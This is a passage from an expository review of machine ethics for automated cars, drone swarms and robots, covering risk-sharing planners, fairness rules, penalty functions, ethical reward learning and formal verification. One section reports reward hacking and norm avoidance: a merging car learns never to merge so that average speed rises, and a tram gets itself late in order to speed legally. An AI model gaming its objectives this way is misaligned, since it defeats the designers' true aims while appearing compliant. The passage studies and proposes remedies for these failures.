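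Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates risk only from the automated car's perspective. When a car cuts in from another driver's blind spot, it may know that the gap is safe, but the other driver does not. They therefore calculate two risks for each possible collision at each moment of the plan: *R*<sub>car</sub>, as the automated car estimates it, and *R*<sub>other</sub>, as it would look from the other road user's position. With *N* other road users, a weight *w* and a discount γ for moments further ahead, the costs are:

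- egoistic: *J*<sub>e</sub> = (*w*/*N*) ΣΣ γ*R*<sub>car</sub>
- altruistic: *J*<sub>a</sub> = (*w*/*N*) ΣΣ γ*R*<sub>other</sub>
- collective: *J*<sub>c</sub> = (*J*<sub>e</sub> + *J*<sub>a</sub>)/2

The collective cost is a total-risk rule because it weights everyone's risk equally and gives the worst-off person no extra protection. If the van's planner made the choice on the icy bend, it would pick A with the egoistic or collective cost and B with the altruistic cost.

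In 683 simulated scenarios, switching from the egoistic to the collective cost raised the automated car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic cost gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer. In merging scenarios, the car covered about 2% more distance with the collective cost than with the egoistic one when other drivers could predict its movements well, and about 1% less when they could not.

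A car that transmits its intended path is easier to predict, so communication might bring some of this benefit. Tolksdorf and colleagues assumed no communication, set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and simulated road users who did not react. Their planner and the 2022 planner each control a single car. A joint planner has many more options to search. If each car has 50 possible paths, two cars have 2,500 combinations and four have 6.25 million.

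### Priority at junctions and merges

Delay is easier to share than injury, because a driver who waits at one junction can go first at the next. Minimising total delay does not ensure that drivers take turns in this way. Suppose letting one car out of a side road would delay each of 20 cars on the main road by 2 seconds, or 40 seconds in all, while holding it back would delay it by 30 seconds. Minimising the total makes the car wait, and if another 20 cars arrive in the meantime, it may have to wait again. Squaring each delay before adding gives long waits more weight. Letting the car out then scores 20 × 2² = 80, against 30² = 900 for holding it back, so the car goes first.

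Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Making for Connected Automated Vehicles at Urban Intersections*, try to balance the group's benefit with each car's own. Every car has an aggressiveness setting κ between −1 and 1, which determines how it weighs speed against safety. At 0.8, speed gets 83% of the weight. The setting also determines how far the car takes part in the group, *p* = exp(−πκ²). A car at 0 takes part fully, while one at 0.8 has a *p* of only 0.13 and mostly pursues its own interest. The program looks for movements that reduce both each car's individual cost and the group's cost, in which each car's cost counts in proportion to *p*. Because the formula squares κ, a very cautious car counts for as little in the group as a very aggressive one, which is hard to justify.

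The researchers simulated four cars at a junction without signals, one of them with a setting of 0.8 and the others close to 0. They compared this mixed method with purely selfish and fully cooperative ones. The speeds are in metres per second (root mean square, a kind of average that gives more weight to higher speeds):

| | Selfish | Mixed | Fully cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive car | 6.29 | 6.14 | 6.07 |
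| Car 2 | 3.09 | 3.35 | 4.02 |
| Car 3 | 4.01 | 4.29 | 4.85 |
| Car 4 | 5.31 | 5.35 | 5.74 |
| All cars | 4.83 | 4.96 | 5.23 |

Hang and colleagues did not report delays, but they can be roughly estimated from the speeds. A 30-metre crossing would take car 2 about 9.7 seconds with the selfish method, 9.0 with the mixed one and 7.5 with full cooperation. The aggressive car would lose less than 0.2 seconds by cooperating fully. The mixed method achieved only about a third of the possible gain in overall speed and preserved only 0.07 metres per second of the aggressive car's speed, though Hang and colleagues present it as a good trade-off.

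With eight cars, the mixed method raised overall speed to 5.77 metres per second, from 4.60 under an earlier method in which cars resolve conflicts among themselves. Every car went faster, but the minimum gap shrank for three of the ten pairs whose paths conflicted. All the vehicles in these tests were connected, with no human drivers.

For merging traffic, Hang, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Decision Making of Connected Automated Vehicles at Multi-lane Merging Zone*, use an explicit fairness rule that no car in a group may bear a higher cost than it would alone. They divide the group's cost by the Shapley method, which averages what each car adds to the cost over every order in which the cars could join. For example, a car on a slip road might lose 8 seconds alone and a car on the main road 2 seconds, but the two might lose only 6 seconds in total if they cooperate. The slip-road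 car adds 8 seconds if it joins first and 6 − 2 = 4 seconds if it joins second. Its share is the average, 6 seconds, which leaves 0 for the main-road car, so each loses 2 seconds less than it would alone.

However, one car can't give the time it saves to another. If the joint manoeuvre actually delays the main-road car by 4 seconds and the slip-road car by 2, the main-road car is worse off than it would be alone. To make up the difference, the slip-road car's owner would have to pay the main-road car's owner, or the system would have to give the main-road car a credit for a later junction. The rule also takes as its baseline whatever each car could get alone. A lorry that can force its way into a gap would face little delay alone, so it keeps that advantage inside the group.

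### Access to low-altitude airspace

Drones have similar conflicts over landing sites and air corridors, but waiting is more dangerous for them because hovering drains the battery. Suppose a corridor has room for 10 flights an hour, a delivery company asks for 90 and a medical courier asks for 10. Dividing the slots in proportion to requests gives the company 9 and the courier 1, and rewards operators for requesting flights they don't need. Equal shares give each operator 5, but the company could then split into several operators to get more slots. Ranking flights by urgency works better if somebody checks how urgent operators say their flights are.

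People on the ground are in the cyclist's position, since they bear noise and risk without taking part. If 100 flights a day follow one route over 200 residents, the daily total is 100 × 200 = 20,000 overflights, counting each resident separately. Sending half the flights along a second route over 300 residents raises the total to 25,000 but halves the number over each resident of the first route. Minimising the total therefore favours one route, while protecting the worst-off residents favours two. An airspace manager that considered only operators' delays would overlook this choice.

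### The German ethics code on trading off lives

Germany has official guidance on some of these questions in 20 rules issued by its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and industry representatives led by a former constitutional judge. Under these rules, vehicles should be designed to avoid dilemmas. If harm is unavoidable, they must accept damage to property or animals to prevent injury to people. They must not distinguish between people by age, gender or physical or mental constitution, and must not offset victims against one another. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

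The commission reconciled these positions by noting that when programmers write the software, nobody can tell who will be hurt. A program that lowers every road user's risk equally is therefore in everyone's interest, much as vaccination is. Once the people are identifiable, sacrificing one to save several treats that person as a mere instrument. Here the commission followed a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on aviation security. The commission could not agree about emergencies in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save.

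By this reasoning, a policy of choosing manoeuvre A is acceptable if every driver is equally likely to be in the safer or the more dangerous position. It is much harder to defend if hatchbacks always get the 7% risk, because the policy then does not lower everyone's risk equally. Manoeuvre C conflicts with another rule, that those who create mobility risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. The code does not specify whether a cyclist in traffic counts as involved, or how large a risk counts as a sacrifice. The commission also held that nobody has a duty to die for others, so a joint planner could not send Goodall's car off the bridge to save the bus passengers.

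In August 2017 the German federal government promised to make the code's principles for unavoidable accidents legally binding (Bundesregierung, 2017). It named avoiding such situations, preventing injury before property damage and ignoring personal characteristics, but did not repeat the ban on offsetting victims against one another. Germany passed an Autonomous Driving Act in 2021. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

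### Central control, surveillance and manipulation

A central controller could find better joint manoeuvres than cars that bargain in pairs. But the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving considered complete connectivity and central control of all vehicles ethically questionable unless the system could reliably rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of the vehicles. It feared that people would lose the freedom to travel unobserved, and held that gains in convenience and safety could not justify that loss. It also described an alternative in which each vehicle drives safely using the information it collects itself. The German federal government agreed that automated and connected vehicles must not lead to total surveillance, and added that nobody may be forced to use them.

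A single joint manoeuvre needs little personal data. The planner needs the vehicles' positions and possible movements for a few seconds, and can use temporary identifiers. Fairness over time requires more data, because the system must recognise the same car at a later junction to give it credit for having waited. The record of these credits could reveal the car's journeys. Designers could store the credits in the car instead, but would then have to stop owners from forging them.

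False data can also shift physical risk. Suppose the planner on the icy bend multiplies each vehicle's risk by its reported number of occupants. With one person in each vehicle, it chooses A. If somebody changes the hatchback's reported number to three, A scores 1 + 3 × 7 = 22 and B scores 5 + 3 × 5 = 20, so the planner switches to B. This lowers the risk to the hatchback's only occupant from 7% to 5% and raises the risk to the van's occupant from 1% to 5%.

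## Weighing harm against the mission inside a drone swarm

Each drone in a swarm chooses its own direction from what it can sense, without a joint planner that has every vehicle's position, directs all their movements and can therefore compare the risks to them. Each drone's program therefore needs a way to weigh harm against the mission. Designers can set that trade-off by hand or have the drones learn it by trial and error. In *Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering*, Hussein Abbass sets it by hand in moral vectoring, a design for drones that drive birds away from airport runways.

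### Clearing birds from a runway

*With Sully in Mind, Caltech Engineers Teach Drone to Keep Birds from Airports* (Lillian, 2018) describes an algorithm that, according to its developers, lets a single drone herd a whole flock of birds out of an airport's airspace. Abbass uses several drones and counts harm and distress to the birds against a plan. His simulator, UTMBirds, covers a square of 20 by 20 kilometres divided into 25 cells. Sydney Airport's three runways occupy one corner cell, and the drones have to move the birds to the opposite corner. Like sheepdogs, the drones stay close enough to make the birds move but not so close that they panic.

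Moral vectoring is one part of a larger method, CASA-RT, for gathering evidence about how ethics affects a mission. The method has five phases:

1. Contextualise: identify the stakeholders, the organisation's policies and how it measures success.
2. Anchor: base the scenarios on real uncertainties, and the decisions on stated objectives and constraints.
3. Structure: build the scenarios and models, then run the experiments.
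4. Assess: work out what the results should change in operations, governance, policies and people's work.
5. Red team: challenge the assumptions and values behind the other phases, including whether everyone in the organisation shares its official values.

The phases form a loop, and analysts can return to an earlier phase after a discovery in any of them. Abbass develops only one component in detail, the moral judgement system, a set of procedures a drone uses to assess moral risks and rank its options.

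### Ten scores for each direction

Air traffic controllers "vector" an aircraft by giving it a safe heading. In moral vectoring, a drone looks for headings that are also morally safe, so its program must measure moral considerations on a scale. Abbass illustrates this with a sheepdog. One axis is the dog's distance from the sheep, and the other is the sheep's stress, which generally falls as the distance grows. When the dog backs away, it moves in both the physical space and the moral space.

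The drones use ten such measures, which Abbass calls concepts of interest:

| Concept | What the drone scores for each direction | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Drones and birds it might hit | Count |
| Injury | Drones and birds it might injure | Count |
| Cohesion | Deviation from the direction that keeps the group together | 0 (none) to 1 |
| Alignment | Deviation from its neighbours' velocity | 0 (none) to 1 |
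| Formation | Deviation from the direction that preserves the formation | 0 (none) to 1 |
| Negative influence | Birds it would come close enough to distress | 0 (none) to 1 |
| Positive influence | Its position in the zone where birds move away calmly | 0 to 1, best at 0.5 |
| Alert | Its position in the zone where birds notice it but stay put | 0 (near) to 1 (far) |
| Out of range | Birds beyond the alert zone | None given |
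| Energy | How fairly the drones share the use of energy | 0 to 1, fairest at 0.5 |

This list already contains some moral choices. Birds and drones count equally in the crash total, so hitting one of each scores the same as hitting two birds. If every direction leads to either a collision or an injury, the drone chooses the injury. Distress is measured only by distance, although Abbass notes in the sheepdog example that the same distance can correspond to different levels of stress.

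A heading that looks safe now can also lead to a collision later. To reduce that risk, the drone has to project more possible futures, which takes computing time it may not have.

### Four judgement subsystems and three kinds of tension

Abbass groups a drone's objectives into four subsystems. The biological or personal subsystem covers the drone's own survival, the social subsystem covers its team's safety and cohesion, the professional subsystem covers the mission, and the moral subsystem covers ethical and legal obligations.

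The subsystems can recommend different actions. If birds are about to reach a runway, the professional subsystem favours speed, while the social subsystem favours flying slowly enough to avoid the other drones. Objectives can also clash inside a single subsystem. If one drone has done most of the work, it would be fairer for the other drones to guide the birds, but those drones might have to approach faster and frighten the birds. Abbass places both considerations in the moral subsystem. This is questionable, because a frightened bird suffers, but making a drone work harder does not wrong it, even if sharing the work evenly saves batteries.

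Abbass's moral tensions are not limited to clashes between ethical approaches. He describes three kinds:

- A moral objective can conflict with the mission. Backing away reduces the birds' stress but leaves them near the runway.
- Two ethical approaches can disagree. Frightening the birds briefly to move them before dark may have the best outcome, while a rule against causing stress forbids it.
- An act can look different from its motive. A drone that holds back out of fairness may appear to be disobeying the mission's leader.

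The scores can represent the first kind of conflict directly. They suit the others less well, because a distress score does not indicate whether causing the distress breaks a duty, and none of the ten concepts measures how an act looks to an observer.

Abbass considers three ways to settle such conflicts. A program could combine every objective into one large optimisation problem, but this would be hard to solve and still need weights. The agents could negotiate, but that becomes too slow as their number grows. He chooses arbitrators, procedures that each handle one type of conflict. They are less likely to find the best overall plan but can work within a time limit.

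### Turning scores into penalties

A penalty function converts each score into a number that is higher for less desirable states. Abbass prefers penalties to rewards because penalties have a natural minimum of zero, so the total measures how far the drone is from a state with nothing wrong. He also avoids mixing positive and negative scores because a reward for moving birds quickly could cancel a penalty for injuring one.

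The function's shape reflects a moral judgement. One designer may think that all crashes are equally bad, however many agents they involve, another that ten crashes are five times as bad as two, and a third that a crash with ten agents is 100 times as bad as a crash with one. Under the first view, if every available direction leads to a crash, the penalty gives the drone no basis for choosing the one with the fewest victims, so Abbass suggests adding a very small amount for each agent involved. He offers ten shapes, including curves that rise early, curves that rise late and curves that are lowest in the middle, which positive influence requires.

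The sizes of the penalties are harder to set. As with any weighted sum, the penalties for enough tolerable acts can add up to more than the penalty for an unacceptable one, and very large penalties can cause numerical errors in the program.

Abbass's worked example concerns injury and flocking, where the flocking penalty is the sum of the penalties for cohesion, alignment and formation. Flocking penalties run from 41 to 70 and injury penalties from 121 to 130. Even the smallest injury penalty is therefore larger than the largest flocking penalty, which seems to protect the victims. A simple sum would not protect them, however:

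| | Injury penalty | Flocking penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy swarm, worst injuries | 130 | 41 | 171 |
| Scattered swarm, mildest injuries | 121 | 70 | 191 |

The sum selects the option with the worst injuries. Injury penalties vary by only 9 points and flocking penalties by 29, so flocking usually determines the difference between two options. Abbass rejects averages for a related reason. Fixed weights make every extra injury count the same, although going from no injuries to one may matter more than going from 1,000 to 1,001. He proposes two alternatives.

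### The point of indifference

One alternative uses the ratio of the flocking penalty to the injury penalty. The lowest possible ratio is 41/130 = 0.315 and the highest is 70/121 = 0.579. The designer chooses a point of indifference, below which flocking has no influence. Abbass sets it at 0.4, which corresponds to a flocking penalty of 48.4 when the injury penalty is 121. (He gives 48.8, apparently a slip.)

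Suppose a direction has a flocking penalty of 45 and an injury penalty of 121. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.372, so the drone gives injury a weight of 1 and flocking a weight of 0. If the flocking penalty is 60 instead, the ratio is 0.496 and the drone may compromise between avoiding injury and flocking.

Abbass's account of the curve above 0.4 is unclear. He describes a cautious phase, in which the drone is reluctant to favour flocking, followed by a bolder one. He puts the change at 0.579 and calls this the midpoint between 0.4 and the upper bound, but 0.579 is the upper bound. The midpoint would be about 0.49, and he also mentions 0.48. He most likely means that the drone increases flocking's influence cautiously up to about 0.49 and more boldly after that. He gives no formula for the weights, so readers cannot calculate what a drone would do at 0.496.

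The part that is clear has a weakness of its own, which appears when the threshold is worked out for every injury level:

| Flocking penalty | Ratio | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 48.4 | Below 0.4 at every injury level | Injury alone |
| 48.4 to 52 | Depends on the injury penalty | Injury alone, or both |
| Above 52 | Above 0.4 at every injury level | Both |

Once the flocking penalty passes 52, injury no longer decides alone, even at its maximum penalty. A badly scattered swarm could therefore accept injuries to improve its formation when injuries are at their worst. Abbass suggests letting the point of indifference rise with the number of injured agents. With these ranges, it would have to rise above 70/130 = 0.538 for injury always to decide at its maximum penalty. A lexicographic ranking with injury first would give the same protection without a threshold, but any difference in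 injury, however tiny, would then settle the choice.

The method also handles only two considerations at a time. Ten concepts form 45 pairs, and Abbass does not explain how to combine the results for several pairs.

### The Morton method

Abbass's other alternative divides the possible combinations of injury and flocking into regions and gives each region its own penalty curve. When the swarm is flocking well, the penalty depends on injury alone. When injuries are low but the swarm is breaking up, the penalty rises slowly at first and then steeply. When injuries are high and the swarm is breaking up, the penalty rises fast and reaches its highest values.

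The curve for a scattered swarm with few injuries starts halfway up the curve for a tidy swarm with injuries, so in this design losing formation counts as worse than injuries in the lower half of the range. That might be right if a scattered swarm is about to collide with something, but it is a judgement about how many injuries are acceptable to keep the swarm in formation.

To avoid drawing regions for every combination of concepts, Abbass compresses the scores into one number with the Morton code, a technique from 1966 for indexing maps. The program converts each penalty to a whole number from 0 to 63, which takes six binary digits, or bits. It then interleaves the bits of the two numbers. If *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the bits of *x* and *y*, counted from the right starting at 0, the code is

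*z* = Σ (*x*ᵢ · 2²ⁱ + *y*ᵢ · 2²ⁱ⁺¹)

For example, let *x* be a flocking value of 5 (000101 in binary) and *y* an injury value of 3 (000011). Alternating their bits from the left, starting with *y*, gives 000000011011, which is 27. The program can recover 5 and 3 by separating the bits. There are 64 × 64 = 4,096 codes, from 0 to 4,095.

States with similar codes are often similar, but not always:

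| Flocking value | Injury value | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0 | 341 |
| 31 | 31 | 1,023 |
| 32 | 0 | 1,024 |

The states (31, 31) and (32, 0) are neighbours in the code, although their injury values are 31 and 0, the lowest possible. If the penalty rises with the code, the drone treats (32, 0) as slightly worse than (31, 31), so it would accept 31 extra steps of injury to improve its flocking by one step. The states (31, 0) and (32, 0) are nearly the same, yet they lie 683 codes apart, about a sixth of the scale. Swapping the two variables only moves the problem to other pairs of states.

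Abbass acknowledges that a single curve based on the code will overestimate some penalties and underestimate others. A program can avoid these errors by decoding the pair and checking which region it belongs to, but then encoding the pair has little benefit. He leaves designers to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed.

The two methods can also give conflicting ratings of the same state. When both penalties are at their maximum, the Morton code is 4,095, the worst possible, but the ratio is 0.538, lower than for a scattered swarm with milder injuries. This happens because the ratio measures the balance between the two problems, not their overall severity.

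Abbass reports the design, the simulator and plots of the penalty functions, but no measured outcomes, such as how many birds the drones moved, how many they distressed or injured, or whether either method did better than a simple weighted sum. He also cautions that the simulated layout does not correspond to an operational scenario, and that the method depends on human experts to choose the concepts and penalties.

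### Learning an ethical weight

Reinforcement learning can set trade-offs without someone drawing each curve by hand. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs do this in the same environment. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that researchers commonly add ethics as an extra reward, penalise unethical acts, or treat ethical behaviour as maximising the group's benefit.

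Agents ignore the extra reward if it is too small and may neglect their task if it is too large. In 2023 Rodriguez-Soto and Rodriguez-Aguilar published a method that guarantees that every agent in a group learns to put the ethical objective first, but it relies on strict assumptions, such as that the agents can observe everything. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) gave up the guarantee to handle larger problems.

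The algorithm was tested on the Ethical Gathering Game, in which five agents collect apples on a grid for 500 steps. Each agent needs 40 apples to survive. Strong gatherers pick up an apple on 85% of attempts and weak ones on 15%, so the weak ones cannot survive without help. Agents can donate apples to a shared box or take apples from it.

An agent's individual reward is +1 for each apple it collects, −1 for each step it spends below 40 apples and −1 for each apple it donates. Its ethical reward is +0.7 for donating an apple it does not need and −1 for taking one it does not need from the box. The agents learn from a single number, the individual reward plus *w* times the ethical reward. The algorithm looks for the smallest weight *w* that produces ethical behaviour:

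1. Train the agents to maximise the ethical reward first and the individual reward second, and record their total ethical reward as a reference.
2. Choose a weight halfway along the search range, which starts at 0 to 10, and train new agents with it.
3. If their total ethical reward is within 4 of the reference, the weight is high enough, so continue in the lower half of the range. Otherwise continue in the upper half.
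4. Stop when the remaining range is no wider than 0.2, and use its upper end.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues ran the search for two groups:

| Test | Two strong and three weak gatherers | Four strong and one weak gatherer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5: high enough | 5: high enough |
| 2 | 2.5: high enough | 2.5: high enough |
| 3 | 1.25: too low | 1.25: too low |
| 4 | 1.875: too low | 1.875: high enough |
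| 5 | 2.188: too low | 1.563: too low |
| 6 | 2.344: too low | 1.719: high enough |
| Chosen weight | 2.5 | 1.72 |

A *w* of 1.25 was too low in both groups. Donating an apple loses 1 and gains 0.7*w*, so it produces a net gain only when *w* is above 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

With no ethical reward, all five agents survived in 10% of runs in the group with three weak gatherers and 66% in the other group. With the chosen weights, these rates rose to 100% and 98%. Weights of 5 or more reduced the individual rewards and hardly improved the ethical ones. The agents learned independently, with no central coordination, which makes the result more relevant to swarms. The method required seven training runs for each group, most of them about 70 million steps long.

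The average survival rate does not show the weakest agent's loss. In the group with one weak gatherer, that agent's average individual reward fell from −7.9 in the reference behaviour to −18.1, while the strong gatherers' rose from 18.8 to 19.9. The strong agents had learned to collect apples faster, which left fewer for the weak one. The algorithm allowed this because it checks only the group's total ethical reward.

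The chosen weight also depends on the group. A weight of 1.72 was enough when four of the five agents were strong, but even 2.34 was too low when only two were. If drones learned their trade-off in a healthy swarm and several then lost power, the same weight might no longer make the others help. The learned reward is also still a weighted sum with a fixed rate of exchange, which Abbass's curves are meant to avoid. The designers chose the 0.7 and the −1 themselves, so the algorithm finds how strongly to promote their idea of ethical behaviour but does not test the idea.

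### Cars that learn to count other people's delay

Researchers have trained driving programs in a similar way. Many borrow a measure from social psychology called social value orientation, which expresses concern for others as an angle. In 2021, *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* applied it to motorway merging, where a car must decide whether to open a gap for another. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), a vehicle with angle θ weights its own delay by cos θ and the cost to society by sin θ. A vehicle with an angle of 0° is purely selfish, and one with a negative angle is competitive.

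Suppose opening a gap delays a car by 2 seconds and saves the merging car 5. Opening it is worthwhile if 5 sin θ is greater than 2 cos θ, which is true for angles above about 22°. *SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single angle cannot separate a selfish driver from a reckless one who cares little about anybody, including themselves. It also criticises models that count everything another driver wants, because a car usually cannot observe where that driver is going or why.

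Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, measure delay directly instead of guessing at motives. They simulate a day's traffic, then run the same day again without one automated car. The difference in everyone else's travel time is that car's marginal cost. The car learns from the reward −(*e* + β*m*), where *e* is its own travel time, *m* is its marginal cost and β sets how much other people's delay counts.

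One of their tests used the street network of Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 vehicles. Human drivers settled into their routes over 300 simulated days, and then 40% of the vehicles became automated and trained for 10,000 more. The table compares travel times with those before automation:

| | Selfish cars (β = 0) | Social cars (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 1.66% longer | 1.06% longer |
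| Automated cars | 3.74% shorter | 3.79% shorter |
| Everyone | 0.50% shorter | 0.88% shorter |

When automated cars took other people's delay into account, the harm to human drivers fell by about a third, though these drivers were still worse off than before. Psarou and colleagues also report that automated cars gain by acting socially, but the gain was only 0.05 percentage points, too small to rely on when results varied by about 0.7 points across three repetitions. Increasing the concern for others by raising β to 0.2 helped human drivers by another 0.1 points, but it left the automated cars 1.3 points worse off and made overall travel times worse.

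The gains also depend on which cars use the social reward. When only the 10% of automated cars with the most influence on traffic used it, their travel times became 0.18% longer than before automation, while those of the selfish automated cars became 4.21% shorter. Owners of the cars using the social reward would have a reason to switch it off. The simulation also kept human drivers' habits fixed while the cars learned, but real drivers would probably respond to the new traffic.

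### How reward design can fail

The delay in that experiment was at least close to what the researchers cared about, but designers often have to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true aim. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true aim under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a program trained on the proxy does worse on the true aim than that ordinary behaviour did.

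*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes a program that controlled a car on a motorway slip road, with average speed as a proxy for short journeys. Higher average speed usually means shorter journeys, but the program learned to stop its car from merging. Suppose 20 cars on the motorway travel at 30 metres per second, and letting one more car merge would slow all 21 to 25. If the extra car stops for good, the person in it never arrives, but the average speed is (20 × 30 + 0)/21 = 28.6 metres per second, which is higher than if the car had merged. Smaller models let the car merge, and larger ones found the loophole. A reward that seems safe when engineers test it with a weak program may therefore fail with a stronger one.

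Laidlaw and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising a program for reaching situations that are rare under ordinary behaviour. In their traffic test and three other realistic settings, programs trained this way achieved the true aim better than the ordinary behaviour did. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) go further in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, training the program against the worst true aim that still has a given correlation with the proxy. Their programs did better in the worst case than those trained with the earlier method, including in the traffic test. However, someone has to estimate the correlation, and a method that stays close to ordinary behaviour also keeps that behaviour's flaws.

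Hand-written penalties can fail for the same reason. Abbass's design uses distance as a proxy for stress, so drones could circle a flock until the birds were exhausted and, by keeping the prescribed distance, still get zero on every score for negative influence.

A program can also exploit the exceptions in a rule, which Alcaraz (2026) calls norm avoidance in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. In one example, an automated tram is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, becomes late, and then speeds. The tram complies with the rule as written but defeats its purpose. In a bird-clearing swarm, a rule might forbid flying close to birds unless they are about to reach a runway. A drone rewarded for fast results could let the birds drift towards the runway until the exception applied.

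Alcaraz's remedy is to have the program learn which of its actions make an exception more likely. If the program triggers an exception it could have avoided, its later behaviour counts as non-compliant. One version excuses a tram that waited for a legitimate reason, such as serving a crowded stop. Alcaraz tested the approach on small examples with a single agent and no randomness. A swarm would complicate it, because the test excuses an agent when the exception has an external cause. If one drone lets the birds drift and a second then flies close to them, the test could excuse both, since the second did not trigger the exception and the first never came near the birds.

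## Proving properties of ethical decisions with formal methods

Formal verification covers every course of events that a description of the system allows, whereas each simulation follows only one. Engineers could run a bird-clearing swarm through thousands of simulations and still miss the one sequence of events in which a drone exploits an exception in its rules. The naval researchers did something similar to formal verification when they tried every sequence of outcomes in a mission order. Others have applied the idea to programs that choose between plans on ethical grounds.

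### How model checking works

*Model checking* automatically and exhaustively checks whether a formal model of a system satisfies a stated property. The model consists of the states the system can be in and the steps that lead from one state to another. The property is usually a formula in temporal logic, where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". For example, □(obstacle → ◇stop) means that whenever there is an obstacle, the vehicle eventually stops. The checker begins at the starting states and follows every possible step until it reaches no new states. If it finds no violation, it has proved the property for that model. Otherwise, it outputs a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads to the violation.

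Dennis (2023) illustrates this in *Verifiable Machine Ethics* with a vehicle that has two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow a path if it believes there is one. A "belief" is an item of data that the program treats as true. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the vehicle always tries to stop when it believes there is an obstacle. If it also believes there is a path, both rules apply. A program that may pick either rule fails the check, which produces a counterexample in which the vehicle follows the path. Giving the stopping rule priority removes the counterexample, and checking all four combinations of the two beliefs then proves the property.

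A search through every path a program could take has to end, so engineers usually reduce continuous readings, such as distance, to a finite set of beliefs. Dennis and colleagues use a tool that does this search by running the decision-making program itself, which avoids relying on a separate model that might differ from the program. The tool still needs a model of the program's surroundings.

### Choosing the least unethical plan

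*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applied model checking to an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft follows its ordinary plans and the rules of the air, and compares plans on ethical grounds only when those are not enough.

The comparison uses a ranked list of principles, following definitions that Dennis and Fisher (2024) restate in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. A principle E*φ* means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow *φ* to be false. A policy is a finite set of principles in a total order, so two principles may tie, but any two can be compared, unlike in a rulebook. For an emergency landing, the most serious principle is not to harm people, followed by not harming animals, not damaging the aircraft, and not damaging property.

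| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

To compare two plans, the program ignores the principles that both violate. The worse plan is the one whose most serious remaining violation ranks higher. If these are equally serious, the worse plan is the one that violates more principles. The aircraft therefore prefers the empty field, treats the road and the power lines as equally bad, and lands among people only as a last resort.

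Dennis gives a second example, in which the aircraft can turn left, turn right or continue. Turning left damages the aircraft and airport hardware. Turning right damages the aircraft and risks hitting people, and continuing risks a collision with a manned aircraft. Both turns damage the aircraft, so that damage doesn't affect the choice between them. Damage to property ranks as less serious than harm to people, so the aircraft turns left.

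The researchers proved that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". They searched the possibilities in three ways:

- They used plans with no content and tried every combination of violated principles. With four principles, each plan has 2⁴ = 16 combinations, so three plans give 16³ = 4,096 cases.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available. This confirmed that the aircraft lands on a road only if it has no empty field.
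- They fixed the plans and consequences but varied whether each plan succeeded.

The result depends on the aircraft's beliefs and covers only the plans available to it. If the camera misses the people in a field, the aircraft can land on them without violating the property. The aircraft also can't choose to ditch in a lake unless someone has programmed a plan for doing so. Because the ordering is lexicographic, even a slight risk to one person outweighs any amount of property damage.

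### The consequence engine

The aircraft relies on a list of what each plan violates. A *consequence engine* works out these violations by simulating each action before the robot takes it. Winfield and colleagues built one for a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target while other robots, standing in for humans, moved towards a hole. The robot normally avoided collisions, but if its simulation predicted that a "human" would fall, it could move into the human's path to make the human turn away.

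In those physical trials, the robot always saved a single human. With two humans in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Testing alone could not show whether the failures came from the engine's choices or from noise and lack of time.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rewrote the engine so that they could check it. Their version scores each predicted outcome as 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. It chooses the action with the lowest total score for humans and uses the robot's total to break ties, so it accepts a collision with a human to prevent a human from falling. If actions are still tied, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its target.

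They checked the engine in isolation by giving it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes, which made 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will let a human fall only if it predicts the same for every other action. They also proved that it selects an action that sends the robot into the hole only if every alternative involves a human or the robot falling, or a human being in a collision.

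The researchers also checked the whole system on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the centre and two humans, each with a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The robot always reached its target, but they could not prove that nobody fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. They instead proved that if the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human never falls.

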